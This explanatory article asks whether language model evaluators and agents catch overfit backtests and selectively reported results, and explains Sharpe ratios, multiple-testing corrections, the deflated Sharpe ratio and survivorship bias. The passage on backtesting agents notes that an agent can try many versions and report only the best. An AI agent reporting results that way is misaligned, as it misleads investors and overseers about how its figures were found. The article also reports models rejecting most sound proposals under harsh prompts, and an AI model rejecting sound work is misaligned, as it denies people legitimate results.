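# Can language model agents detect overfit backtests and selectively reported evidence?

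## Backtests, sellers' claims and AI evaluators

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. Fund managers and researchers run backtests before they commit money to a strategy, and sellers put the results in their brochures. US securities rules class these results as "hypothetical performance", and an investment adviser may advertise them only on certain conditions. One condition, according to the law firm Troutman's guide *The SEC's New Marketing Rule*, is that the adviser has policies to keep such figures relevant to the audience's likely finances and aims. A backtest can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Someone who tries enough strategies on the same history will find one that did well by luck, and a seller can show that one and leave out the rest. Language models now judge claims of this kind, and some also run the backtests.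 Experimenters have only recently begun to study whether the models catch the errors.

A hypothetical vendor offers an investor a strategy for trading US shares. In a backtest on five years of daily data, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.5. The vendor does not say how many strategies it tried before choosing this one.

Such omissions are common. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 75 papers that test trading systems built on language models and found that 39 didn't discuss the search over configurations. Another 23 gave a count, but 13 of those counts were repeated runs of a single configuration, which measure how much results vary between runs rather than how widely the authors searched. On a strict reading, 17 of the 75 papers (23%) disclosed the search or adjusted for it. These shares are approximate because the papers come from one curated collection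 and language models classified them. The vendor's headline figure is also not extreme for this literature. Among the 13 papers that stated a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, the median was 2.0.

### What a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 means

A return is the percentage gain or loss over a period. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, roughly what short-term government bills pay, divided by the volatility of those returns. Volatility is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they scatter around the average. Suppose the vendor's strategy beat bills by 5%, 25%, 15%, 5% and 25% in its five years, an average of 15%. The yearly figures differ from the average by 10, 10, 0, 10 and 10 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 400. Dividing by four (one less than the number of years) and taking the square root gives a volatility of 10%.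 The Sharpe ratio is 15 divided by 10, or 1.5.

With daily data, the same calculation divides an average of about 0.06% a day by a daily volatility of about 0.63%, which gives a ratio of 0.0945. Multiplying this by the square root of 252, the usual number of trading days in a year, gives the annual figure of 1.5, provided that each day's return is nearly uncorrelated with the next day's. For comparison, a share index that beat bills by 6% a year with a volatility of 15% would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.4.

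Whether the 15% is worth paying for depends on what else the investor could have held. A benchmark is the alternative used for comparison, often an index. If a low-fee index fund beat bills by 12% a year over the same period, the vendor added 3 points. A factor is a characteristic, such as a low price relative to profits, that tends to move the returns of many shares together. Suppose cheap shares beat expensive ones by 10% a year and the strategy had 0.8 units of exposure to that gap. Then 8 of the 15 points come from holding cheap shares, which the investor could probably do elsewhere for a small fee. The other 7 points are due to the vendor's skill or luck.

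Which data shaped the strategy also matters. Suppose the rule buys a share when its price rises above its average over the last N days. The vendor tries N at 20, 50, 100 and 200 on the first four years and keeps 50. Those four years are in-sample data because they helped to choose the rule. The fifth year is out-of-sample if nothing in it influenced the choice. A holdout is a strict form of out-of-sample data that the vendor sets aside and does not consult until the strategy is final. If the vendor checks year five, dislikes the result, switches to N = 100 and checks again, year five is no longer a holdout, though the brochure may look the same.

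### What a p-value promises

The usual test of whether a worthless strategy could have produced the vendor's figure starts by assuming that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero (the null hypothesis). The t-statistic measures how far the observed average return lies from zero, in units of the error that chance would typically cause. *Sharpe Ratio* (2023), a set of notes on the measure, points out that the t-statistic equals the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of returns. Five years hold about 1,260 daily returns, so the vendor's daily Sharpe ratio of 0.0945 gives a t-statistic of 0.0945 × √1,260, or about 3.35. An index with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 would reach only 0.9 over five years, and would need 25 years to reach 2.

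The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the null hypothesis is true. For a t-statistic of 3.35 it is about 0.0004, or one chance in 2,500. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) states the guarantee behind such a figure. If the null hypothesis holds, a valid p-value falls at or below any chosen level, say 5%, in at most that share of repeated samples. The guarantee covers an analysis that the analyst fixed without looking at the data. The paper gives the example of a minimum wage study in which the analyst looks at teenagers and at adults, then reports whichever group shows the larger effect. Each test would be valid on its own, but choosing between them with the same data breaks the guarantee, even if the analyst describes the chosen test accurately and did not intend to cheat. The vendor's one in 2,500 is therefore correct only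 if the vendor fixed the strategy before looking at the data, and the investor cannot tell from the brochure whether that happened.

Even when the vendor was scrupulous, a reader can misread the results in a second way. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists five common mistakes with the measure, including taking a p-value for the probability that an investment works. Calculating that probability also requires knowing how common good strategies are. Suppose that one vendor strategy in 100 has a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5 and the other 99 have no edge. The prior odds, meaning the odds before any evidence, are then 1 to 99. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

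A profitable holdout year is weak evidence. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5 beats bills in about 93% of years and a worthless one in 50%, so the likelihood ratio is 1.9 and the odds that the strategy is genuine remain below 2 to 99. The five-year backtest is much stronger evidence if the vendor tried only one strategy. A genuine strategy would show a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 or better about half the time and a worthless one 0.04% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,250 and odds of about 13 to 1 that the strategy is genuine. Even then, the chance that it is worthless is about 7%, far above the p-value of 0.04%. Each further strategy the vendor tried makes a high Sharpe ratio more likely to arise by chance, which lowers the likelihood ratio by an amount the investor cannot work out without the trial count.

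### Scoring an evaluator

An evaluator is a person or model that judges a claim from the evidence supplied. Its recall is the share of flawed items that it flags as flawed, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags. If 20 of 100 backtests are flawed and an evaluator flags 16 of those and 8 of the 80 sound ones, its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is 8 here. A flag therefore raises the odds that a backtest is flawed from 1:4 to 2:1, matching the direct count of 16 flawed backtests among the 24 flagged.

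Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, built 48 flawed backtests and paired each with a clean control that differed in only one detail of method. When they showed the code to the model DeepSeek V4 Flash without a list of possible flaws, it flagged 35 of the 48 flawed backtests and 45 of the 48 clean ones. Its recall was 73% and its false-positive rate was 94%. The recall alone would have suggested a passable auditor. If we take these rates as the chances of a flag on each kind of backtest, however, the likelihood ratio is about 0.8, so a flag should make a reader slightly less inclined to think the backtest flawed.

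Researchers use different denominators for the "false-positive rate". *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of models as referees of scientific papers, divides the false flags by all the flags that a system raised on clean papers. Under a more structured prompt, one system's false flags on machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its rate rose from about 9% to 13% because its total number of flags fell faster, from 131 to 69. An author can use this rate to judge how far to trust a given flag, but it does not measure the chance that a sound paper will receive one. For analysts who look for an effect themselves, the term means the share of data sets containing no effect in which the analyst reports one.

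### Models that answer and agents that act

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text. It writes by predicting the next word or word fragment, drawing one from its predictions, adding it to the text and repeating. The user's instructions are called the prompt. Someone who pastes the vendor's brochure into a prompt and asks for an opinion gets one answer, based on the brochure and what the model learned in training.

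An agent is a model that runs in a loop. In the loop Gunsilius and colleagues describe, the model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a program. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to decide what to do next. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this cycle of acting and checking with answering single questions. Given the vendor's file of daily returns, an agent could recompute the Sharpe ratio and compare the strategy with an index. If it also had the code, it could test whether the result holds when 50 days is changed to 60. Even then, it could not work out how many strategies were abandoned, because the file contains only the winner.

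Agents can also produce backtests. The benchmark *BacktestBench* (2026) comes with a system that takes a strategy described in ordinary words, fetches the data, writes the code and runs the simulation. Like a vendor, such an agent can try many versions and report only the best, so how it runs and reports its own backtests needs testing as much as its judgement of other people's work.

A model's output is partly random, so the same agent can reach different verdicts on the same files, and one run is weak evidence of how the agent generally performs. The model also keeps no memory between runs unless someone gives it its earlier notes. This lets a researcher repeat the same task with altered data, which is hardly possible with a human analyst.

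### Four abilities that are easily confused

The claim that a model "can detect" an overfit backtest, one chosen or tuned to fit chance features of past data, may mean only that the model can explain overfitting or pick it from a list. Ulesov and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash caught all 48 flawed items when the prompt listed the possible flaws. Without the list, it caught 35, so it failed to notice 13 flawed items unprompted. An investor who asks a model whether to buy a vendor's strategy supplies no such list, and a model that can explain multiple testing may not ask how many strategies the vendor tried.

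A model that can spot a flaw in a claim may still fail to give the claim less weight. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that models which readily spotted an impossibly small margin of error in a claim shown alone still gave that claim weight when it appeared among other sources. An investor needs the model's confidence to fall by the right amount, and the likelihood ratio provides a standard for this. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt mentions a predictor that is right 25% of the time and otherwise picks among the wrong options at random. Such a predictor names option D a quarter of the time whether or not D is correct, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a reader should ignore it. Both models tested moved substantially towards the option it named, even when the prompt described the predictor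 as never right. The right adjustment is harder to state for a vendor who doesn't disclose the number of trials, because it depends on that number. A good evaluator might ask for it, or say how the verdict would change with it.

Then there is the matter of leaving sound work alone. A model that rejects everything has perfect recall, and it would also turn away an honest vendor who registered one strategy in advance and tested it once. Harsh instructions can push models a long way in this direction: in *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, models under an aggressive prompt rejected on average 64% of the sound proposals. (The benchmark calls these false negatives, because it counts "sound" as the positive answer.)

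### Why finance suits the test

Finance has formal definitions for judging whether a study was sound, while in many fields a judge of research has to rely on other judges' opinions. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, points to two. One is the probability of backtest overfitting, which analysts estimate by repeatedly dividing the data into a part for choosing strategies and a part for checking the choice. The other is the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares the observed Sharpe ratio with a threshold that rises with the number of trials and the spread of their results. Given the full record of a search, an examiner can calculate roughly how much a model should have discounted the winning strategy's result.

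Examiners can also create test cases with known answers by planting a flaw in an otherwise clean backtest, or by simulating returns for a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is zero.

Researchers who test an evaluator on real strategies can check its verdicts against later returns, which often show which claims held up, though seldom quickly. If a vendor's strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5, its measured ratio over the next five years should fall between about 0.6 and 2.4 in 19 cases out of 20. If the true ratio is zero, the range is about −0.9 to 0.9, which barely overlaps with the first. Over a single year, the ranges widen to about −0.5 to 3.5 and −2 to 2, and any result between −0.5 and 2 would fit either case. A fair test of the evaluator's verdicts therefore needs either a long wait or many strategies.

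## How trying many strategies makes luck look like skill

A test at the 5% level passes one worthless strategy in 20 on average, so someone who tests 20 unrelated worthless strategies has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. Running many tests is called multiple testing, and it makes some tests likely to pass by chance unless the standard of proof rises. A trial is any strategy, setting or specification that the analyst tried, reported or not.

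Overfitting means fitting a strategy to chance features of past data. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives a narrower definition that a computer can check. A process for choosing strategies overfits if the strategy that ranks first in-sample has an expected rank below the median out-of-sample. The process can pass this test even if the winner's Sharpe ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.5 on new data, provided most of the discarded strategies did worse.

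### Innocent search and p-hacking

P-hacking is trying analyses until one is statistically significant and reporting that one. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a fraud that works similarly. An adviser emails a market forecast to, say, 1,024 people, telling half that shares will rise next month and the other half that they will fall. The adviser then drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and repeats the exercise with the rest. After ten months, one person has seen ten correct forecasts in a row and doesn't know about the other 1,023 people.

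Bailey and colleagues think that most people who sell overfit strategies sincerely believe in them. A strategy with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions, and an analyst who wants good settings will naturally compare them. Software makes this easy. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) describes a commercial platform that starts by default with 50 random sets of parameters and evolves better ones over 20 generations. A single run therefore involves roughly 1,000 backtests, but the user sees only the winner.

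Searching many strategies for the best result inflates that result by the same amount whether or not the vendor means to mislead. An honest vendor may, however, be more willing to disclose how many strategies were tried, if someone recorded the number.

### The best of N worthless strategies

How much a search inflates the best strategy's measured performance depends on how much each strategy's result varies by chance. The variance of a measured annual Sharpe ratio is about (1 + SR²/(2q))/y, where SR is the true annual ratio, q is the number of returns per year and y is the number of years. A worthless strategy has an SR of zero, so the standard error of its measured ratio over five years is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

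Suppose the vendor tried N worthless strategies with normally distributed returns, and that each strategy's results are independent of the others'. Each measured Sharpe ratio is then 0.45 times a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest of them is 0.45 times the largest of N draws, so we need to know how large that draw tends to be.

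If Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x, then all N draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)^N. Let a be the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N, so that on average one of the N draws lands above it. For N = 100, a is 2.33. Above a, the chance that a draw exceeds a given level falls almost exponentially as the level rises. Let b be the distance above a at which that chance has fallen by a factor of e, about 2.72. For N = 100, b is 0.35.

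A single draw therefore exceeds a + bx with probability of about e^(−x)/N. All N draws stay below that level with probability (1 − e^(−x)/N)^N, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as N grows. This limit is the Gumbel distribution, whose mean is the Euler–Mascheroni constant γ, about 0.577. The expected largest draw is then a + γb. Written out in full, with Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of Φ, this is the approximation that Bailey and López de Prado use:

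E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

For 100 trials, the formula gives 2.33 + 0.577 × 0.35, or 2.53. Multiplying this by the standard error gives an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.13 over five years for the best of 100 worthless strategies. For 1,000 trials, the expected largest draw is about 3.26 and the Sharpe ratio is 1.46. The vendor's 1.5 is higher than both, and it would take about 1,400 independent worthless trials for the expected best to reach it.

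The expected best Sharpe ratio rises slowly with the number of trials, and much faster as the history shortens. Bailey and colleagues calculate that, on one year of data, the best of only 10 worthless configurations should have a Sharpe ratio of 1.57. They use the same formula to calculate a minimum backtest length, the number of years needed to keep the expected best at a chosen level. To keep it at 1, an analyst can try about 7 independent configurations with two years of data, or about 45 with five years. They describe the minimum length as necessary but not sufficient, since a longer backtest can still be overfit.

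They also ran such a search on 1,000 days of randomly generated prices. They looked for the best monthly trading rule among 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that did not account for the search gave a p-value below 1%, although the prices contained no pattern.

It is less settled how such a strategy will perform for its buyer. If future returns don't depend on past ones, the buyer should expect the strategy's true Sharpe ratio of zero. Bailey and colleagues argue that losses are likely, because market gains often reverse and the search selects the strategy that has gained most. Their simulations do produce losses, but they assume the reversal, for instance by forcing every strategy to have the same average return over the whole period. Whether a given strategy's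 returns reverse depends on its market.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turn the expected best into a test. Instead of comparing the measured Sharpe ratio with zero, they compare it with what the best of the trials would show by luck. The test also corrects for returns that are lopsided or prone to extreme values. The formula is:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4) SR²) )

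Here SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per day, T is the number of days, γ₃ is the skewness (how lopsided the returns are) and γ₄ is the kurtosis (how common extreme returns are). For normally distributed returns, γ₃ is 0 and γ₄ is 3. The threshold SR₀ is E[max] multiplied by the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios, and it is zero when there is only one trial.

The vendor's daily Sharpe ratio is 0.0945 over 1,260 days. If the trials were independent and worthless, with normally distributed returns, the standard deviation of their daily ratios would be about 1/√1,259, or 0.028. For 100 trials, the threshold is therefore a daily ratio of 2.53 × 0.028, or 0.071. The vendor's ratio is 0.82 standard errors above that threshold, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.79.

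| Trials | Expected best Sharpe ratio by luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio of the vendor's 1.5 | Chance that the best worthless trial reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9996 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.79 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 33% |

The same brochure is thus close to conclusive or close to uninformative, depending on a number that the vendor left out.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is one minus a p-value, though people usually describe it as the probability that the true Sharpe ratio exceeds what luck would show in the best trial. It therefore has the same limits as any p-value. With 100 trials, the deflated ratio of 0.79 looks weak, yet the best of 100 worthless strategies would reach a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 only 4% of the time. The two numbers differ because the deflated ratio tests whether the true Sharpe ratio is above 1.13. That is a demanding standard,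 since a strategy with a true ratio of 0.8 would fall short of it but still be well worth having.

The last column of the table also lets us correct the investor's odds for the number of strategies tried. With one trial, and one genuine strategy in 100 beforehand, the odds were about 13 to 1 that the vendor's strategy was genuine. If the vendor instead tried 100 strategies, and the chance that the batch contained a genuine one was still only 1 in 100, the best result would reach 1.5 about 52% of the time with a genuine strategy in the batch and 4% of the time without one. That is a likelihood ratio of about 13, so the odds that the batch contains a genuine strategy are 13 to 99, or roughly a 12% chance. With 1,000 trials the chance is about 2%. If wider searches find more genuine strategies, the chance falls less.

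Many analysts require a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95. This protects against luck, but an evaluator that rejects everything below the threshold will also reject many sound strategies. With 100 trials and five years of data, a strategy needs an observed Sharpe ratio of about 1.87 to pass, and one whose true Sharpe ratio is 1.5 will pass only about a fifth of the time.

Small calculation errors can also change whether a strategy passes. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) tests a strategy on Chinese shares and reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.63 over about 756 days, chosen from about 50 configurations. Using a threshold Sharpe ratio of 0.93, it reports a deflated ratio of 0.978, which passes comfortably. But the formula gives about 0.88 with the paper's own skewness and kurtosis, which fails. Checking this takes only the five published inputs and a calculator,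 so it is reasonable to ask an AI evaluator to do it.

### How much of the 1.5 to believe

An investor deciding how much money to commit needs an estimate of the true Sharpe ratio as well as a test. One way to get an estimate is to subtract the expected luck from the winner's measured ratio, which with 100 trials gives 1.5 − 1.13 = 0.37. This is right if all 100 strategies have the same true ratio. If some are better than others, the winner is probably one of the better ones, and subtracting the full 1.13 takes away too much.

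*Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) compares this correction with several others on simulated strategies. The James–Stein estimator, which pulls the winner's result towards the average of all the trials, performed best overall. The more of the spread between trials chance can explain, the stronger the pull. Suppose the vendor's 100 trials averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Their variance is then 0.36, and chance accounts for 0.2 of that. About 45% of the variance therefore reflects real differences between the strategies, so the estimate for the winner is 45% of 1.5, or 0.68. Subtracting the expected maximum did as well or better in some of Pav's simulations, especially when the strategies fell into one good group and one bad group. Pav cautions that the simulations may not resemble real searches.

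The deflated Sharpe ratio treats all of the spread among trials as luck, including the part that comes from real differences in quality. In the same example, a spread of 0.6 raises the threshold to about 1.52. The vendor's deflated ratio is then 0.48, although the best estimate of the true Sharpe ratio is a respectable 0.68.

Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu propose a third method in *Backtesting*. They adjust the p-value for the number of tests, then find the Sharpe ratio that would have produced the adjusted p-value in a single test. They call the percentage reduction in the Sharpe ratio a haircut. The simplest adjustment, Bonferroni's, multiplies the p-value by the number of trials. For the vendor, 100 trials turn a p-value of 0.0004 into 0.04, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.78 and a haircut of 48%. With 1,000 trials, the ratio falls to 0.12 and the haircut rises to 92%. Harvey and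 Liu call the investment industry's usual flat 50% haircut a serious mistake. In this example, it would be about right for 100 trials but far too small for 1,000.

Their method also gives the minimum profit a strategy needs to count as significant. According to CFA Institute (2016), this minimum depends on the significance level, the number of observations, the volatility and the assumed number of tests. With the vendor's 10% volatility, five years of data and 100 tests, the Bonferroni adjustment at the 5% level requires about 1.23% a month above Treasury bills. The vendor's 15% a year is 1.25% a month, just above this minimum.

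### The probability of backtest overfitting

A holdout looks like a simpler remedy, but Bailey and colleagues list several weaknesses. Analysts already know roughly how markets behaved in the held-out years. One period may flatter or punish a strategy by chance, and splitting a short history leaves too little data on both sides. A holdout result also takes no account of how many strategies the analyst tried on it. Their alternative uses every part of the history both for choosing and for checking, and estimates how often the choice disappoints. They call the method combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. For the vendor it would run as follows:

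1. Put the daily returns of all the trials into a table, with a row for each of the 1,260 days and a column for each of, say, 100 trials.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16 blocks of about 79 days.
3. Choose 8 of the 16 blocks as the in-sample half and leave the other 8 as the out-of-sample half. There are 12,870 ways to do this (the paper misprints the number as 12,780).
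4. For each split, find the trial with the best Sharpe ratio in-sample, then find its rank out-of-sample, where 1 is the worst and 100 the best.
5. Divide the rank by 101, one more than the number of trials, to get a relative rank ω, and calculate the logit, ln(ω/(1 − ω)). A winner that ranks 30th from the bottom has ω = 0.30 and a logit of −0.86. A negative logit means that the winner fell below the median.
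6. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the logit is zero or below.

A result near 0 means strategies that win in one half of the history usually do well in the other. A result near 0.5 means picking the winner works no better than picking at random. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a selection process when the result exceeds 0.05.

They tried the method on the random prices from their monthly trading rule, and it gave a 55% probability of overfitting. When they added a real effect to the first five days of each month, the search found it, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, and the probability fell to 13%. The method distinguished two backtests with fairly close headline figures, though even the sound one would have failed the 5% cut-off.

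A second set of simulations mixed 99 worthless strategies with one good one over 1,000 days. The probability of overfitting was 0.7 to 0.8 when the good strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1, and 0.1 to 0.2 when it had a ratio of 2. Doubling the history to 2,000 days lowered the probability for a ratio of 1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. With no good strategy, the probability was close to 1, although one might have expected 0.5. This happened because the simulation forced each worthless strategy's returns to average exactly zero over the whole history, so a strategy that did well in one half had to do badly in the other.

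The probability describes the search as a whole and can mislead about an individual strategy. If all 100 trials are equally good, the in-sample winner will fall below the median out of sample about half the time, which will look like heavy overfitting even if every strategy makes money. A vendor can also lower the probability by adding strategies that were bound to fail, because the winner will then easily beat the median. If an analyst uses the probability to guide the search, it is no longer an independent check, because the search will find strategies that score well on it by luck.

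### White's reality check

The econometrician Halbert White published an earlier test, the reality check, in 2000. It tests whether the best of a set of strategies really beats a benchmark, accounting for the other strategies in the set. It uses a bootstrap rather than a formula for the expected maximum. The bootstrap builds alternative histories by drawing from the real one.

The analyst first subtracts the benchmark's return from each strategy's return on each day and notes the largest average. A computer then builds an alternative history of the same length by drawing blocks of days at random, with repeats allowed, using the same days for every strategy. It calculates each strategy's average in that history and subtracts the strategy's real average. This subtraction removes any real advantage over the benchmark but leaves the random variation in returns unchanged. The computer records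 the largest result and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of alternative histories whose largest result is at least as large as the largest real average.

Because every strategy is measured on the same resampled days, two near-identical strategies rise and fall together and count as little more than one. The analyst doesn't have to estimate how many independent trials there were, and the returns don't have to follow a bell curve.

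The test can be too cautious because very poor strategies with volatile returns widen the range of results that luck appears able to produce. Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) reduces this problem by changing the centring, as *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) explains. Romano and Wolf (2005) extended the approach to identify every strategy that beats the benchmark, while limiting the chance of even one false selection.

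### A higher hurdle for everyone

The methods so far require at least a trial count. The probability of overfitting and the reality check also require the daily returns of every trial, including the abandoned ones. An investor who has only a brochure has neither the count nor the returns. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) offer a rule that needs only the t-statistic. They counted at least 316 factors that researchers had tested as explanations of share returns. After allowing for this search, they concluded that a newly claimed factor needs a t-statistic above 3.0, rather than the usual 2.0. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which most published market anomalies fail a hurdle of this kind.

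The vendor's t-statistic of 3.35 passes the hurdle of 3.0, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 1.34 over five years. The hurdle addresses other people's searches of the same price histories, which the vendor's own records could not account for. A vendor who tests one idea from a published paper has run one trial, but the researchers who wrote it and their competitors may have run hundreds.

The weakness of the 3.0 hurdle for t-statistics is that it stays the same however many strategies someone has tried. It was set for academic research on factors, and a vendor with an optimiser may search far more widely. The best of 100 independent worthless strategies has about a 13% chance of a t-statistic above 3.0, and the best of 1,000 has about a 74% chance. For someone who specified a single strategy in advance, 3.0 is stricter than necessary. An evaluator who knows only the t-statistic can use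 the hurdle as a rough screen, but passing it is weak evidence of skill when the vendor may have tried many strategies.

### Where the corrections fail

Real trials are rarely independent. A rule that uses a 50-day average and one that uses a 51-day average make nearly the same trades, so counting them as two trials overstates the size of the search. If every pair of trials has a correlation of r, the expected best Sharpe ratio is multiplied by √(1 − r). With 100 trials and a correlation of 0.8, it drops from 1.13 to 0.51, about the same as for five independent trials. If the 8,800 combinations in the random-price search had been independent, the expected best Sharpe ratio would have been about 1.9. The search found a best of 1.27, which is closer to the expected result for 100 independent trials.

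To account for similarity among trials, Santoni and colleagues estimate an effective number of independent trials from the correlations among the parameter settings. Another option is to keep the full count and use the observed spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios, which is already narrower when the trials are alike. Doing both corrects for the similarity twice and makes the threshold too low.

The observed spread of Sharpe ratios across trials is not always available. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a test of automated trading decisions, logged 545 trials, but most of them measured something other than a Sharpe ratio, so it used the theoretical standard error instead. With only 139 days of test data, the threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, far above anything its strategies achieved. Counting every trial was careful, but with so little data almost no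 real strategy could have passed.

Unrecorded trials are a bigger problem because they always make the result look better. A vendor who ran 1,000 trials but discloses only 10 will report a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.96 instead of 0.54. Leaving failures out of the table also lowers the estimated probability of overfitting and the p-value from the reality check. None of these methods can detect missing trials from the submitted figures.

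Non-normal returns usually affect the deflated ratio less than the number of trials does. If the vendor's daily returns had a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, both far from normal, the deflated ratio for 100 trials would fall only from 0.79 to 0.78. Correlation between one day's return and the next has a larger effect, and the standard formula doesn't account for it. A correlation of 0.1 in all the trials would raise the standard errors by about 11% and lower the deflated ratio to about 0.69. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) derives a formula that allows for both non-normal returns and this correlation.

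The choice of returns can matter more than either. Zheng planted genuine signals among simulated strategies that all moved with the market. When the test used total returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio rejected every genuine signal because market swings swamped the strategies' own results. Once Zheng subtracted the market's return, a set of four checks that included the deflated ratio accepted a genuine signal in 98% of runs at a t-statistic of 4, but in only 7% at a t-statistic of about 1.5.

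Success in simulations may not carry over to real markets either. Santoni and colleagues combined the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of overfitting, Hansen's test and two other checks into one score. On simulated data, the score ranked a strategy with a real edge above one without in 98.9% of comparisons, and the deflated Sharpe ratio alone did so in 98.8%. In a pre-registered test on real market data they had not used before, they found no significant relationship between the score and later performance. Few of the strategies in that sample had any edge left to find, so the result doesn't show that the score is useless, but it also provides no evidence that the score predicts returns.

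All of these methods also rely on the backtest's returns being correct. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* warns that deflation can't correct a bias that affects every configuration alike. If the simulation ignores trading costs, all 100 trials look better than they should, and comparing them won't reveal the error. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* notes that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple testing and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio in another backtesting program. A strategy that uses tomorrow's prices will also pass, because its results are too good to be luck. *What survives honest evaluation?* demonstrated this with a planted example.

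## Survivorship bias and look-ahead: data that already contain the outcome

Survivorship bias arises when data leave out the funds, shares or products that failed. Look-ahead occurs when a backtest uses information that was not available at the time of the simulated decision. In both cases the outcome has shaped the data before the vendor tests anything, so a vendor who tries one strategy and reports it honestly can still publish a false result. Counting trials doesn't help, because the deflated Sharpe ratio makes no deduction for a single trial.

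A longer history doesn't correct these biases either. The luck of the best trial shrinks with more years of data, but a bias in the data can add to the return every year. Suppose a worthless strategy has an annual volatility of 10% and gains 5 percentage points a year from such a bias. Its t-statistic will be about 1.1 after five years and 2.2 after 20, so the extra data make the false result look more certain.

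### Funds that vanish from the database

Suppose ten funds open at the same time. Over the next five years, eight earn 7% a year and two earn 2%, and the managers of those two then close them. The ten funds averaged 6% a year, but a database that lists only open funds will show 7%. A vendor who tests a single rule on that database, such as buying every fund in equal amounts, will overstate the return by one percentage point a year, even without trying many rules and picking the best.

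Leaving closed funds out of a database can also make past returns appear to predict future returns. Suppose half of all funds are risky and gain or lose 20% each year on the toss of a coin, while the other half gain or lose 5%. Any fund that loses more than 10% closes and leaves the database. After two years, every risky fund still listed has gained 20% twice, while the steady funds average zero. The first year's best funds are also the second year's best, although nobody had any skill. Brown and colleagues (1992) analysed this link between volatility and survival in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*. Their numerical examples produced an effect strong enough to account for the evidence, recent at the time, that past fund performance predicts future performance.

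Whether this happens depends on when managers close funds. If they wait for several bad years, the funds that vanish are mostly repeated losers. The survivors then include more funds that recovered after a bad spell, and past performance looks less informative than it was. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) found weaker persistence among surviving US funds than in the full set, so survivorship does not explain the persistence in that sample.

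The effect on average returns is easier to estimate. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed every fund in a group that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received. Later papers summarise their estimates differently. Carhart (1997), in an earlier paper also called *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, says they found a bias of between zero and two percentage points a year, and cites estimates of 0.8 and 1.4 points from two other studies.

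Carhart and his co-authors assembled 2,071 diversified US share funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. The funds that disappeared had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. Leaving them out raised the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, 0.37 in five-year samples and 0.94 in 20-year samples. The bias grows with sample length because managers seem to judge a fund on several years of returns, so a bad year early in a long sample is more likely to contribute to a closure before the sample ends than a bad final year.

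A survivorship bias of 0.37 points hardly matters in a five-year backtest showing 15% a year. The bias may be larger for individual shares, because a closed fund returns its remaining assets to investors, while a bankrupt company's shares can lose all their value. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, caution that estimates of the bias in mutual funds do not transfer directly to backtests of agents that trade shares.

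### Fund incubation

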